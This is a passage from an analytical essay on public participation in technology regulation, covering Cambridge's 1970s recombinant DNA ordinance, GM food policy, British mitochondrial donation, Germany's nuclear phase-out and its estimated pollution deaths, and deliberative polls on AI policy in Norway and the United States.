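In February 1976, Harvard University advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classifieds about plans to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people attended. In June, another newspaper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then called hearings. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts these events in a history of how the Boston area regulated recombinant DNA research.

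The first hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Two weeks later, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also wanted a review board, and left the city manager, James Sullivan, to choose its members.

Sullivan appointed residents, among them a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor. Not all were novices, since one was a specialist in infectious diseases. He explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was between scientists, and he doubted he could find experts who had not already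 taken a side.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 witnesses and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It then unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with more safeguards than the NIH required. On 7 February 1977, the council, which had split 5–4 over the moratorium, voted 9–0 to enact the recommendations.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding in the city and added to them. Laboratories had to train all their staff, test the altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any had colonised the researchers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member. The ordinance banned experiments in the most hazardous class. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day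 and possible closure.

The rules that informed citizens wanted were therefore similar to the ones experts had already written. The council could have adopted the NIH guidelines unchanged in the summer of 1976, and most of the same research would have gone ahead about seven months sooner. The citizens' additions also hindered some researchers. Baltimore complained that the city forbade work he could legally have done elsewhere, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories. The extra precautions were probably unnecessary, because the danger turned out to be so small, but it would be unfair to judge the board by evidence that did not exist in 1976.

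The agenda also stayed narrow when ordinary residents made up the board. Sullivan had asked the board about public health, and it wrote in its report that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond its remit.

The best evidence that the early debate mattered is what happened when biotechnology companies arrived. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, its managers knew that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places, but one of them wrote that the battle had already been fought there, while nearby towns were uncertain. A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had never debated the subject. About 200 residents came to a meeting and were not reassured when a founder offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. The firm gave up on Somerville, opened in Boston after another dispute, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. That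 year, no citizen turned up to oppose Biogen's plan for a much larger Cambridge plant.

This comparison is fairly good because the towns were next to each other and faced the same technology within a few years. It is not perfect, because both firms wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Cambridge badly needed jobs and tax revenue. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that Vellucci promised to "roast" him in public but told him privately that he was welcome.

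The ordinance survived with industry's support as well as the public's. By 1979, the city's oversight committee had lost so many members that it could hardly function, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. The mistake came to light when Biogen applied. The company wanted rules that would not change after it had spent millions of dollars on a building, so it worked with the city on a new version. Banks and landlords later asked the city for proof that a firm had passed its review. By 2024, 90 communities in the area had rules on recombinant DNA, and the industry had promoted many of these rules.

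### GM food in Europe and America

European governments made their first important decisions on GM food before most shoppers were aware of the issue. In 1996, the European Union (EU) approved imports of an American soybean modified to survive a weedkiller. Exporters mixed it with ordinary soya, which is an ingredient in many processed foods, so people ate it without knowing. The same spring, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. This gave Europeans good reason to doubt claims that a new food was harmless.

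Campaigners and newspapers attacked GM food, and supermarkets took it out of their own-brand products. From late 1998 until 2004, the EU approved no new GM crops. No law required this, but several governments blocked applications until the EU agreed to stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules. In 2015, the EU let member states ban GM crops it had approved, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory.

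American policy was far more stable, although the public had little part in making it. In 1992, the Food and Drug Administration decided to treat GM foods much like any others, and GM varieties now dominate American maize and soya. The main political dispute was over labels. Vermont required them from July 2016, and within weeks Congress overrode its law with a national one that let companies disclose GM ingredients through a code shoppers scan with a phone, instead of words on the packet. The national law partly met the demands of the large majority who wanted labels, but many of them would never see the information. It is unclear how much they lost, since Americans were almost as keen to label foods that contain DNA, as most foods do.

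Britain formally consulted its public in 2003, seven years after the soya arrived. The government paid for a six-week debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent board ran. *GM crops?* (McCarthy, 2003) reports 675 public meetings, though The Open University reports estimates from 400 to 700. About 37,000 people returned feedback forms. More than half of those who took part said that GM crops should not be introduced under any circumstances, according to a BBC report reproduced in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003).

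Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, and people who already disliked GM food had the most reason to do so. To check how much this mattered, the debate's evaluators had the polling firm MORI interview a representative sample of 1,363 people straight afterwards. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reports that only 36% opposed GM food. The forms gave a less accurate picture of the country than the interviews, despite outnumbering them by 27 to one. The gap between the forms and public opinion is probably wider than these figures suggest, because a person can oppose GM food without wanting to rule out the crops forever.

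The survey still found widespread concern. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85% thought people knew too little about the long-term effects on health, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. Yet 56% thought GM crops could benefit people in developing countries, so many respondents evidently saw both risks and benefits. A minister could have used these answers to design a policy, such as slow approvals under an independent regulator, but would not have guessed that policy from the forms.

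*Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reported that the more people engaged with the subject of GM crops, the harder their attitudes became. If this is right, informed preferences would have been further from a permissive policy than the views in the MORI poll were. The pattern among people who sent in forms is weak evidence, since hostility may have led them to engage. The organisers also ran ten discussion groups that excluded people with much prior knowledge. These are a better test because the same people met at the start of the debate and again at the end. But ten groups are not many, and what their members learned between meetings depended on where they looked.

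In March 2004, the British government rejected both a general ban on GM crops and general permission for them. It approved one variety of GM maize, with conditions, and the maker withdrew it within weeks. EU law gave ministers little freedom to impose a ban, so the 37,000 people who filled in forms had been commenting on a decision that Britain only partly controlled.

### Strong opponents and what they knew

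Later research suggests that people can be engaged with an issue without knowing much about it. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked people how well they understood GM food and then tested their knowledge of science, with items such as "All plants and animals have DNA". The surveys covered more than 2,000 American and European adults, according to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019).

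The more strongly people opposed GM food, the more they thought they knew about it and the lower they scored on the test. People with milder views who felt better informed generally were, but the strongest opponents who felt better informed tended to know less.

People who know little about a risk but feel like experts have little reason to look things up or ask an actual expert, which makes it harder for them to form a grounded view than for people who know they are ignorant. If they are also more likely to fill in feedback forms, an open consultation will over-represent the citizens whom new evidence is least likely to reach.

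The study shows that strong opposition and low scores go together, but not that teaching people genetics would change their minds. Some people oppose GM crops because of weedkillers or the power of seed companies, and they could be right about both even if they know little science. Fernbach and colleagues found the same pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change, so it would be rash to assume that strong critics of AI know little about it.

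The study also seems to conflict with the finding that engagement hardened opinion in Britain. Both could be true if, as people read about a controversy, their confidence in their knowledge grows faster than the knowledge itself. But this is a guess, because the British debate included no measure of scientific knowledge and Fernbach and colleagues did not follow anyone over time.

Europe kept its strict rules for more than 20 years and has now loosened them for some crops. On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a regulation on "new genomic techniques", which include gene editing. Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of these plants. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most GM rules, unless they tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide.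 Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels.

*EU council adopts new NGT regulation for gene edited crops* (2026) reports that seeds in the first category will carry a label but food made from them will not, and that most of the rules will apply from mid-2028. Shoppers who want to avoid such food can still buy organic products, in which both categories remain banned. The public's reaction to a second generation of unlabelled modified food is still unknown, but it will be a better test of whether European opinion has changed than any poll so far.

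### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy and have a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors take a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and replace its main set of DNA with the main set from the mother's egg. The child inherits nearly all of its genes from its parents and a few from the donor, which is why newspapers wrote of "three-parent babies".

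British law banned mitochondrial replacement, so doctors could not offer it until Parliament acted. In early 2012, ministers asked the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to find out what the public thought, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Have Your Say on Mitochondria Replacement* (2012). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, had already begun studying the ethics so that the arguments would be available first, according to its *More on mitochondria*. A scientific panel reviewed safety in 2011, 2013 and 2014, according to the HFEA's *Third scientific review* (2014).

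The regulator used five methods, according to Participedia: workshops where members of the public learned about and discussed the technique, a representative survey, open meetings in London and Manchester, a focus group of patients, and an open questionnaire. The methods made up for each other's weaknesses. The survey reached a cross-section of the public but gave people little time to think, while the workshops gave a small number of people more time. The patients knew most about the disease, and the questionnaire let committed opponents set out their case in full. The questionnaire drew more opposition than the survey or the workshops did, so a government that had relied on it alone might have repeated the mistake of treating GM Nation?'s forms as representative of public opinion.

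The regulator's chair, Lisa Jardine, reported "broad support" for allowing the treatment, according to BioEdge's *Three-parent children in UK possible after HFEA report*. Some people worried about safety but trusted the scientific experts to deal with it. That trust helps explain the support, but it also means that participants' informed preferences depended partly on trust in the people who had informed them.

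Opponents thought the proposal had consequences beyond one disease. *Human Genetic Engineering on the Doorstep* (2012), a briefing against it, pointed out that more than 60 countries had laws against genetically altering human beings, and warned that breaking this consensus would lead to "designer babies". A finding of broad support does not rebut this argument, because most of the people affected have not been born.

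In February 2015, the House of Commons approved the treatment by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Clinics still needed a licence and the regulator's approval for each patient. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported that seven women had given birth to eight healthy babies after the treatment. The share of the babies' mitochondrial DNA that carried the fault ranged from undetectable to 16%, which is below the level that normally causes disease. Nobody yet knows how they will fare as adults, but the law has lasted more than a decade without a serious attempt to repeal it.

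### What three cases can show

| Case | Who decided | When citizens had a say | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | City council, on a residents' board's advice | Before Harvard's new laboratory opened | Lapsed by accident, then revived and widely copied |
| GM food, Europe | EU and national governments | In Britain, seven years after the first GM soya | Approvals stopped, then stricter rules and national bans |
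| Mitochondrial donation, Britain | Parliament | More than two years before the vote | Still in force |

In Cambridge and in the mitochondrial case, governments heard from informed citizens early, and the policy lasted. Europe first approved GM food without this early input, and the approvals collapsed within about two years. These cases fit the idea that early public input makes policy last, but three others do not. American policy on GM food has lasted since 1992 with very little public input. In 1994, a panel of 16 British lay people spent months studying plant biotechnology and gave it qualified support, but this did not prevent the backlash. In December 2015, with hardly any public debate, Congress used a clause in a spending bill to bar American regulators from considering mitochondrial donation, and that ban has also lasted.

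Durable policy is not necessarily good policy. In the last example, a less durable law might have been better for American women who carry a mitochondrial disease.

Differences between the cases other than public debate could by themselves explain the results. Mitochondrial donation offered a visible benefit to families who had chosen to take the risk, whereas shoppers bore whatever risk GM soya carried without being asked and got no benefit they could see or taste. Trust also differed, as British patients had two decades of experience with a fertility regulator, while the beef scandal had just discredited the officials responsible for food. Governments may also be more willing to consult the public early when they expect it to agree.

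As at Asilomar, some of the people who build AI have warned about it and proposed limits on their own work. But Berg doubted that the Asilomar model could work again where economic interests are strong, and in 1975 there was almost no biotechnology industry. The NIH could also withhold grants from scientists who ignored its guidelines, whereas the leading AI companies do not depend on government grants.

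Like GM soya, AI reached the public before anyone asked what the public wanted. Users can see what a chatbot does for them, so people are more likely to accept chatbots than they were to accept GM soya. The comparison is closer for hidden uses of AI, such as screening job applications. An applicant who discovers that a program has been rejecting her may feel much as European shoppers did when they learned that their food contained GM soya.

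Cambridge is the most encouraging precedent for AI, because its residents reached a unanimous view on a technical risk that scientists disagreed about. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a historian's work on the Cambridge hearings and explicitly connects them to AI. Biotechnology companies in Massachusetts later complained about a patchwork of local rules, a complaint also made in the AI preemption dispute, but they offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. This remedy would only partly work for AI, because a town can inspect a laboratory inside its borders but can do little about an AI model that runs on computers in another state.

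The mitochondrial dialogue had a much easier task than a general consultation on AI would have. It concerned a single technique, which was illegal until Parliament approved it, so patients lost time while the country decided, but nobody could go ahead in the meantime. Most uses of AI are legal unless someone bans them. Thirteen years passed between the ministers' request and the report of the births, whereas AI companies replace their best models within months. Even a board as quick as Cambridge's might finish assessing a model after its developer had withdrawn it. It would do better to consider questions that outlast any one model, such as who should have to prove that a system is safe before its release.

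## Nuclear power: when policy follows public fear

Most Germans supported the government's 2011 decision to give up nuclear power. The decision probably caused thousands of deaths, because coal replaced much of the lost electricity and pollution from coal plants kills people. The public may have been worse off because the government did what most people wanted, whereas critics of AI policy usually complain that governments ignore the public.

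### How Germany gave up nuclear power

Hundreds of thousands of Germans marched against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, but governments went on supporting it for decades, according to Deutsche Welle's *Atomausstieg trotz Energiekrise* (2023). That support continued even after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread fallout over much of the country. Policy changed after 1998, when the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens, a party that grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. The coalition banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of existing ones by 2022.

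In 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right government pushed Germany's last reactor closures back into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and about 250,000 Germans protested over the following weeks. Merkel suspended the extension almost immediately and took eight older reactors offline. By May, the government had decided to close those eight for good and the other nine by 2022.

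Nothing had gone wrong at a German reactor. The Fukushima accident was still some evidence about the safety of German reactors, since Japan is also a rich country with skilled engineers, but Germany does not have tsunamis like Japan's.

In a June 2011 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 54% of Germans supported Merkel's response, according to Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (2023). In a 2015 survey by Goebel and colleagues, 81% favoured the phase-out. By April 2023, after an energy crisis had delayed the last closures by a few months, only about a third of Germans told ARD that closing the remaining three reactors was right. In a YouGov poll from the same month, reported in Kyllmann's *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants* (2023), 26% wanted a complete phase-out, 32% wanted to keep the reactors for a limited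 time and 33% wanted to keep them indefinitely. The government closed all three reactors on 15 April.

The phase-out therefore matched public opinion when the government chose it, but not when the last reactors closed. Even then, 58% wanted nuclear power to end eventually, so the timing had lost more support than the goal.

### What replaced the reactors

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates the cost of the phase-out by modelling Germany's electricity supply with and without it. The economists trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly observations from power plants and from the cables that carry electricity across Germany's borders. The model predicted each plant's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and the other plants available. They ran it twice for 2010 to 2017, once with the closures and once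 as if the closed reactors had kept running at about 80% of capacity. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

In tests on data left out of its training, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their annual output. The annual figure matters more here because the costs are yearly totals.

The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. One terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Hard coal supplied an extra 28.5 TWh, net imports 10.2 TWh and gas 8.3 TWh.

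| Yearly effect of the phase-out | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs, including imports | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident and waste costs | −0.2 |
| Total (after rounding) | 12.2 |

The largest cost is from about 1,100 extra deaths a year, valued at $7.9 million each. In the version Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022, the total cost was lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but most of it still came from air pollution deaths.

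The Fukushima accident prompted Germany's nuclear phase-out, but the benefit from avoiding accidents appears very small. Using one of the highest estimates of Fukushima's cost, $750 billion, Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the phase-out would pay for itself only if Germany would otherwise have had a one in three chance of a similar accident over 21 years. They also cite an estimate of how often such accidents happen worldwide, which implies a chance of 1% or less if German reactors were as dangerous as the average reactor.

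### How solid the estimate is

The total depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life. At $3 million per life, a low figure from the OECD, the yearly cost falls from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. Researchers cannot trace individual deaths to a power plant, so they multiply the extra pollution by its average effect on death rates. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors instead of the plants' reported emissions, and counted only people within 20 kilometres of a plant, the cost of deaths fell to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. The American advocacy group ACSH objects that many air pollution studies cannot adequately account for diseases that take years to develop. WePlanet (2026), which campaigns for nuclear power, gives a much higher toll of 24,000 premature deaths in total, but it assumes that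 coal replaced nearly all of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues found that imports and gas replaced about a third of it.

A different objection comes from the German anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt, which argues that the phase-out created pressure to expand renewable energy, and that this expansion has replaced the nuclear electricity and helped cut coal power by 38%. But coal power could have fallen further if the same wind and solar farms had replaced coal plants instead of reactors. The argument works only if Germany would have built far fewer wind and solar farms without the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that, without it, renewables would have produced 30 TWh a year less by 2017, based on how much Germany raised its official target after the 2011 decision. Their estimate of the yearly cost fell only to $10.4 billion.

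Death rates for different energy sources provide a rough check. The figures below, from Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020), include deaths from accidents and air pollution.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

At 25 deaths per TWh, Germany's extra hard coal power alone would kill about 710 people a year, which is between the two estimates from Jarvis and colleagues.

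The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Some reports in the early 2000s put Chernobyl's eventual toll as high as 60,000, though later research suggests this was far too high. Even with 60,000 deaths, nuclear power's death rate would be about 0.7, well below that of gas. So the phase-out very probably led to more deaths, though how many is much less clear.

### The case for insulated experts

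Stephen Breyer, an American judge who later joined the Supreme Court, thought regulation often went wrong this way. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he argued that the public misjudges a risk, Congress responds with rigid laws, and agencies fill gaps in the science with very cautious assumptions. In his view, the country then spends huge sums on tiny risks while neglecting bigger ones.

Breyer described a dispute over $9.3 million of extra cleaning at a waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp where no children played. It was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm, and the extra cleaning would have raised this to 245 days. Breyer wanted a small, prestigious group of civil servants, protected from political pressure, to compare risks across agencies and direct money to where it would do the most good.

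*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how public fear can grow without much new evidence. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. Suppose Anna sees a reactor accident on the news and says she is frightened. Ben knows little about reactors, so he treats Anna's fear as evidence and repeats it. Carla hears them both and becomes even more worried. Dev has doubts but keeps quiet because he does not want to seem callous. As more people talk about the danger, it comes to mind more easily for others. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade. A politician listening to them would hear three people worrying about reactors and nobody disagreeing, although only Anna had formed her view from the news.

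Activists often try to start cascades, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that this sometimes does good. To limit the harm, they proposed better insulating civil servants from mass demands for regulation and giving the public an easily accessible database of scientific information about risks. Sunstein (2001) wrote more bluntly in *The Laws of Fear* that sensible law "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people".

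Caution can also be dangerous. Sunstein (2005) argued in *Precautions against What* that nobody can take precautions against everything, because each precaution creates risks of its own. Germany's extra coal pollution is one example, and Japan may provide another. Jarvis and colleagues cite research by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, who found that Japanese electricity prices rose after reactors closed, so people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather.

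Sunstein also used the availability heuristic to explain why countries fear different things. A March 2026 poll in SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026) found that 40% of Germans thought their country was right to give up nuclear power. In a parallel Austrian survey, 76% thought Austria was right to do without it. Chernobyl affected Austria more than Germany, so the difference fits Sunstein's explanation. But Austria has never generated nuclear power, so Austrians may simply approve of what they are used to.

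Germany's phase-out only partly fits the theory of cascades. A cascade could explain why Merkel reversed the policy within days of an accident on the other side of the world, but not why Germany had already agreed to close its reactors a decade earlier, when there had been no major accident for years.

### Replies to Breyer and Sunstein

Defenders of the public reply that other things matter besides deaths. Slovic found that lay people also weigh catastrophe, consent and fairness. A nuclear accident can empty whole towns, and nuclear waste burdens people who have had no say. A table of deaths per TWh hardly addresses Germans' main concern about nuclear power. In the 2026 German poll, 54% were afraid because nobody had solved the problem of storing waste, while only 22% were very worried about a serious accident in Europe.

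This is a good argument for counting more than deaths, but a weaker one for the phase-out. People who live near a coal plant have not consented to its pollution either, and future generations will bear much of the damage from its carbon emissions. If the chance of an accident was about 1%, the expected loss from accidents was around $7.5 billion over 21 years, compared with about $250 billion for the phase-out. Justifying the phase-out as protection against catastrophe would therefore require treating a dollar lost in a nuclear accident as more than 30 times as bad as a dollar lost gradually. At the low end of the published cost range, the factor would be closer to ten, which some reasonable people might accept.

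A second reply is that experts and agencies make mistakes too. Viscusi and Gayer give examples of behavioural and political biases affecting government policies. Insulating officials from voters can also make it easier for industry to capture them, because they are still exposed to its influence. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, the company that ran the plant. If that is right, the accident that frightened Germany happened partly because regulators were too close to the industry and too distant from the public.

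Secrecy also gave people good reason to distrust nuclear experts. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until two days after the accident, when a Swedish nuclear plant had already detected the radiation. Tepco admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records. A citizen who knew this could sensibly give less weight to official reassurances, even if those in her own country were true.

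So the replies weaken the case for Breyer's remedy more than they defend the German decision. A group of insulated experts might have kept the reactors open and saved lives, but if voters distrusted the experts, the next government could have overruled them. Kuran and Sunstein's public database is easier to defend, because it lets citizens check what the experts tell them. But it might not have helped much in March 2011, because frightened people are unlikely to look up deaths per TWh right away.

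### Taiwan changes course

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party took office in 2016 with a promise to make the island a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025, and wrote the phase-out into law. In November 2018, voters chose in a referendum to abolish that provision. Two months later, the economy minister ruled out restarting reactors or extending their lives, partly because of "strong public objection". The last reactor closed in May 2025. That August, a referendum on restarting it failed because too few people voted.

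Taiwan voted again on 28 November 2026, and about 62% of valid votes favoured ending the nuclear-free policy, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The opposition Kuomintang, which proposed the referendum, argued that Taiwan needed reliable electricity for its computer chip and AI industries. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) reports that turnout was 62.79%, up from 29.53% in the previous referendum. Much of the increase probably came from holding the vote on the same day as local elections.

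The result clearly shows what voters preferred, but it is doubtful that their preference was informed. A public can go from fearing a technology too much to fearing it too little without learning much about it. The question was whether voters supported using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy", which invites a yes. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), barely saw the subject mentioned during the campaign and thought the Kuomintang had used it to get its supporters to the polls.

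The vote does not restart any reactor. The cabinet said it would respect the result, but that a restart would require safe plants, a solution for the waste and "social consensus". The last condition makes it easy for the cabinet to refuse, as the government did after 2018. Still, workers are refurbishing the plant that closed in 2025, and it could run again within about two years.

Switzerland may also reverse its policy. Blackburn (2026) reported in *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants* that parliament had voted in June to lift the ban on new reactors that followed a 2017 referendum. Opponents are expected to force another referendum.

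German opinion also changed, but after the reactors closed. By March 2026, 53% of Germans thought the phase-out had been wrong, yet only 39% wanted nuclear power in the country's future electricity supply, far fewer than wanted solar or wind.

### Fear, caution and AI

Between March and May 2011, German policy followed public opinion about as closely as policy can. If the cost estimates are even roughly right, it still left the public worse off. In the argument's five premises, policy goes wrong because officials act on something other than public opinion, but German officials followed an opinion that many people probably held without knowing how many deaths coal pollution causes. Poor understanding can therefore make policy too strict as well as too lax, and a government that always follows the polls can make either mistake.

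It is harder to say whether the phase-out also diverged from *informed* preferences. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that the phase-out's popularity may reflect a lack of information about costs and benefits. But the 2015 survey does not show how many supporters would have changed their minds if told about the 1,100 deaths. Some would probably have said that Germany should close its coal plants too.

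AI rules could also have hidden victims. If a badly designed safety rule delayed an AI system that detects cancer, the patients who died because of the delay would be as hard to identify as the people who died from coal pollution, and no one would protest on their behalf. An AI disaster, like a reactor accident, would be widely reported within hours. Demand for new rules would then be strongest right after the disaster, when people had had the least time to think about them.

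Sunstein's advice to follow the statistics would help with some AI risks more than others. Regulators can count fraud losses or wrongful rejections by a hiring program, and could use those counts to correct the public if it worried about the wrong risks. There is no equivalent of deaths per TWh for loss of human control. AI specialists who want to calm or alarm the public have to rely much more on their own judgment than nuclear engineers, who could answer public fear with decades of operating records.

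## The case for informed public input into AI regulation

Germany's nuclear phase-out gave voters the policy they asked for, though many may not have known its consequences. Governments could avoid such mistakes by leaving decisions to experts insulated from political pressure, or by asking citizens what they want after they have studied the question. The argument's fifth premise is that informed input of this kind from citizens would bring AI policy closer to the public interest. Researchers know a fair amount about how learning changes people's opinions of AI, but very little about whether officials then act on those opinions.

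### Two ways to consult informed citizens

A deliberative poll measures how opinion changes when people learn about a subject. It usually has five steps.

1. Researchers survey a random sample of the population.
2. Participants read a briefing with the main facts and the arguments on each side.
3. They discuss the subject in small groups, and each group agrees on questions for experts.
4. Experts with different views answer these questions in front of everyone.
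5. Participants privately answer the original survey again.

Researchers usually also survey a control group twice, without any deliberation in between. Suppose support for an AI law rises from 50% to 65% among participants, but also rises from 50% to 55% in the control group because of something in the news. Deliberation then explains about 10 of the 15 points.

Members of a citizens' assembly are also chosen by lot, but they meet for longer and write recommendations together. The 150 members of France's climate convention spent seven weekends on 149 proposals, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lot. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* reports that the OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies worldwide by November 2021.

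A deliberative poll is better for estimating informed preferences, because it has a control group and its participants don't have to agree. A citizens' assembly is more useful to an official who needs a proposal, because its members have to notice when two popular ideas conflict, whereas poll respondents can support both.

### Learning about AI in Norway

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll on whether the Norwegian government should use AI in deciding where refugees settle, which people on sick leave attend a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners get parole. The poll took place in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, with 118 people in the treatment group and 89 in the control group.

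Participants rated each use from 1 (very strong opposition) to 7 (very strong support), with 4 as neutral. The averages below come from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). The last column is the change in the treatment group minus the change in the control group.

| Use of AI | Treatment group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Effect |
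|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28, 5.22 | 4.19, 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32, 5.17 | 4.00, 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58, 4.49 | 3.49, 3.42 | +0.97 |

Learning raised support for all three uses by nearly a point. Average opinion on using AI in parole decisions moved from mild opposition to mild support. Participants were still warier of this use than of the other two, by about the same margin as at the start, so they had not become enthusiastic about just anything involving AI.

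This experiment gives people who want stricter AI policy some reason to doubt that an informed public would agree with them, as they often assume. If Norway had kept AI out of parole decisions because people disliked the idea, it would have followed the public's expressed preferences but perhaps not what an informed public would want. But people can want the government to use AI and also want strict rules on how it does so.

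The researchers drew a random sample of 24,001 people, and only 207 took part. Among participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants. Reweighting the results by age, gender and county made almost no difference, but it could not correct for the gap in education. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so the improvement they reported may partly reflect greater confidence.

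### A briefing without a discussion

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a cheaper method. Respondents work alone online, where they read a briefing, rate arguments for and against each proposal, and then give their own view. Experts on each side check the material beforehand. In the summer of 2025, 1,202 American adults answered a survey of this kind, described in the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

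Seventy-nine percent of respondents supported requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and healthcare, to pass a government test before anyone uses them. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats. Of all respondents, 78% supported government audits of programs already in use, and 74% wanted companies to disclose how they had trained these programs if the government asked.

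Between 59% and 69% of respondents also found each argument against regulation convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. Since 79% supported the test, at least 38% of the sample must have supported it despite finding a given argument against regulation convincing. Unlike the supporters of DNA labels, who saw no drawback, many of these respondents apparently accepted that the test would have one and still wanted it.

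The survey is much weaker evidence about the effect of learning. The published results include no answers from before the briefing and no control group, so the 79% support for the test might have been the same without the briefing. Support was 81% in the programme's 2024 survey, which used the same method. Respondents also came from panels that people choose to join, and the response rate was 7.9%.

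Even a briefing that both sides have checked can push people in one direction. According to *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the programme's summary of the results, respondents read that the proposals were "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs". Most people approve of testing new drugs, and a comparison with the paperwork for a building permit might have been equally defensible but won less support.

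### Colorado's AI act

In 2024, Colorado passed a law to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about them. It never took effect. A state task force on the law split between public interest groups and technology companies and "found little to agree on", according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing*. In August 2025, legislators met in a special session and seemed to have a compromise, but it fell apart before they could pass it. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado special session leads further delay states AI law* quotes a complaint that the technology industry had turned against the deal overnight. A software trade association said the deal had fallen short. Senator Robert Rodriguez then amended his bill so that it only delayed the law to June 2026.

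That October, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the proposals in the act. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and how to divide legal responsibility between the developers of a system and the "deployers" who use it.

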